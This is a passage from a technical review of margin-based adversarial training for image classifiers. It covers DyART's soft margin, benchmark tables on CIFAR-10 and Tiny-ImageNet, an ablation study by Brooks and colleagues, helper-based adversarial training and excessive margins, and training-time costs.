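The soft boundary is where Φ equals zero, and the soft margin is the distance to it. Finding a point on the boundary takes one backward pass per iteration, however many classes there are. The approximation is never below the highest rival logit, so increasing the soft margin raises a lower bound on the true distance. On the soft boundary, the true class's logit can still exceed the highest rival logit by up to log(K − 1)/β for K classes, which is 0.44 for ten classes and β = 5.

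DyART begins with ten epochs of ordinary training, because only images with a positive Φ have a soft margin. It then minimises the sum of two terms: the average cross-entropy on clean images, and λ times the summed loss on the soft margins divided by the batch size. It finds each boundary point with 20 iterations of an adapted version of FAB.

These points are approximate. Xu and colleagues check that each one lies close to the boundary and partly check whether it is the nearest boundary point, but they drop the strictest part of the test because passing it would take far more iterations. DyART may therefore train on distances that are too long, but it measures them in input space instead of inferring them from the output.

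### Results and cost

The table compares DyART with other methods on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at five bounds. All the networks are WRN-28-10, trained without extra data.

| Method | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 85.65 | 79.08 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 32.94 | 16.12 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 77.69 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 36.65 | 21.59 |
| MMA | 83.22 | 74.24 | 64.42 | 44.02 | 26.45 | 13.78 |
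| GAIRAT | 86.59 | 76.72 | 64.64 | 38.16 | 19.01 | 7.55 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 83.96 | 77.65 | 69.11 | 50.14 | 31.57 | 16.98 |
| DyART | 85.55 | 79.21 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 35.74 | 20.79 |

At 8/255, DyART is 16.5 points ahead of GAIRAT and about 4.5 ahead of MAIL-TRADES. But both weighted methods do worse than plain adversarial training here, so beating them is weak evidence for the value of exact distances. Against TRADES, a stronger baseline, DyART leads by 0.4 points at 8/255 and by 2.6 points on clean images, but TRADES is ahead at the two largest bounds.

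The results also cast some doubt on the gain that Wang and colleagues found for MAIL-TRADES. Their large network did half a point better with MAIL-TRADES than with TRADES, whereas Xu and colleagues' network did 4.1 points worse. However, Xu and colleagues used a bias of −1.5 and a slope of 1 instead of Wang and colleagues' 0 and 2, and these settings may not be the best ones for MAIL-TRADES.

Xu and colleagues list results for 12 combinations of DyART's settings on this network. Accuracy at 8/255 ranges from 53.50% to 54.82%, and half of the combinations fall below TRADES. Raising r₀ to 20/255 with a linear cost function gave 54.82% at 8/255, 24.80% at 16/255 and 82.23% on clean images. This is better than TRADES at both bounds, with slightly lower clean accuracy, so DyART can modestly improve the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy.

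On Tiny-ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained with DyART reached 18.02% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 17.79% for MART and 16.46% for adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was also the highest, at 49.71%. Xu and colleagues did not run GAIRAT or MAIL on this dataset.

Training on 10 million additional images from a generative model raised DyART's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 93.69% on clean images and its robust accuracy at 8/255 to 63.89%. The gain in robust accuracy was about 9 points, far more than any difference between DyART and TRADES. There is no comparison network trained with another method on the same data and schedule.

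Xu and colleagues timed a single update on a batch of 128 images with a ResNet-18. It took 46 milliseconds for ordinary training, 531 for adversarial training with ten-step PGD, 573 for TRADES and 1,171 for DyART with 20 iterations. At those speeds, 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 would take about 25 hours with DyART and 12 with ten-step PGD. With ten iterations, DyART took 743 milliseconds per update, but Xu and colleagues give no accuracy for that version.

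### Simple and complex margin methods

*Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) examines which parts of DyART matter. It starts with the first-order loss of Elsayed and colleagues, applied only to the strongest rival class, and adds parts of DyART to it. The experiments train VGG-16 networks, an older and smaller design, on CIFAR-10. For each method, the table gives the version with the highest accuracy under APGD at 8/255.

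| Method | No attack | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
| First-order loss | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| With burn-in | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, λ = 25 | 85.15 | 26.78 | 0 |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, λ = 1,000 | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| With FAB distances | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 |
| With FAB distances and soft boundary | 85.26 | 25.70 | 0 |
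| Full DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

Only the full method withstood AutoAttack. The version with the best APGD result had 49.26% accuracy under APGD but 0.13% under AutoAttack, which is strong evidence of gradient masking. One possible cause is enlarged logits, since they reduce the first-order loss and weaken attacks that maximize cross-entropy. Brooks and colleagues could have checked this by dividing the logits by a constant before running APGD.

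Their results don't support their conclusion that penalising short distances more heavily is very beneficial. At λ = 25, the exponential cost did slightly worse than the original penalty. The large gain came at λ = 1,000, which they didn't try with the original penalty, and that gain vanished under AutoAttack.

More accurate distances did not help on their own either. Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART succeeds because it computes the gradient of the distance accurately. This is plausible because the formula applies the update at the boundary, where an attack succeeds, and does not reward larger logits. But no version added only the accurate gradient, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the whole combination. The experiment also didn't include a VGG-16 trained with plain adversarial training, so it can't show whether 33.24% is good for that network. DyART's clean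 accuracy is 16 points below that of ordinary training.

### Distances that grow too large

MMA and DyART stop pushing the boundary away from an image once the distance between them reaches a limit. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, argue that adversarial training can increase this distance too much along some adversarial directions, and that this lowers accuracy on clean images.

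The distance between two images of different classes limits how far both can be from the decision boundary. Suppose the images differ by at most 20/255 in any pixel value. A network that classifies both correctly has a boundary somewhere on the line between them, so their distances to the boundary can't add up to more than 20/255. If one distance is 15/255, the other is at most 5/255.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), as a variant of TRADES with an extra term. For each image x, an attack finds a perturbation δ within the usual bound. The helper example is x + 2δ, and its label is the class that an ordinarily trained network assigns to x + δ, which is often wrong. With a bound of 8/255, HAT trains the network to predict the correct class up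 to 8/255 from x and, if the helper's label is wrong, to switch to that class by 16/255 in the same direction. *HALO* (2025) reports that HAT achieved a better tradeoff than TRADES, with similar robust accuracy.

*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) makes the same case for limiting the distance. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) describes how clean accuracy can stay high on training images but gradually fall on validation images when the boundary moves too far from the training images. IMA raises its limit on the distance during training, so a user can watch for this decline and choose the limit accordingly.

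Excessive distance from the boundary is another reason to put less weight on safe images, regardless of the network's capacity. But an image can be too far from the boundary in one direction and too close in another, and a single weight for the whole image can't correct both.

### When to compute the distance

Computing distances during training is hard to justify if they are only used to choose example weights. DyART's updates take more than twice as long as those of adversarial training, and a linear cost function works as well as a convex one at 8/255. The extra time makes more sense when a model has to withstand attacks of several sizes, or when a few points of clean accuracy matter. Even then, a fair comparison would give TRADES the same computing time, for example to train a larger network.

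Increasing input-space distance directly may also make the logit margin less useful for identifying vulnerable inputs after training, since it did so poorly in the DyART network that Ngnawé and colleagues tested.

Measuring distances on only an occasional batch takes much less computation. Running 100 iterations of FAB on one batch every ten epochs would add a few per cent to the computation of adversarial training, and the speed formula could then be used to count the vulnerable images that the boundary is approaching. Xu and colleagues made this measurement only for adversarial training and DyART. On the network from ordinary training, the boundary approached 29.2% of the images within 4/255 of it under adversarial training, and 15.3% under DyART. Making the same measurement for MAIL and GAIRAT would test whether their weighting keeps the boundary from approaching the images with the largest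 weights.
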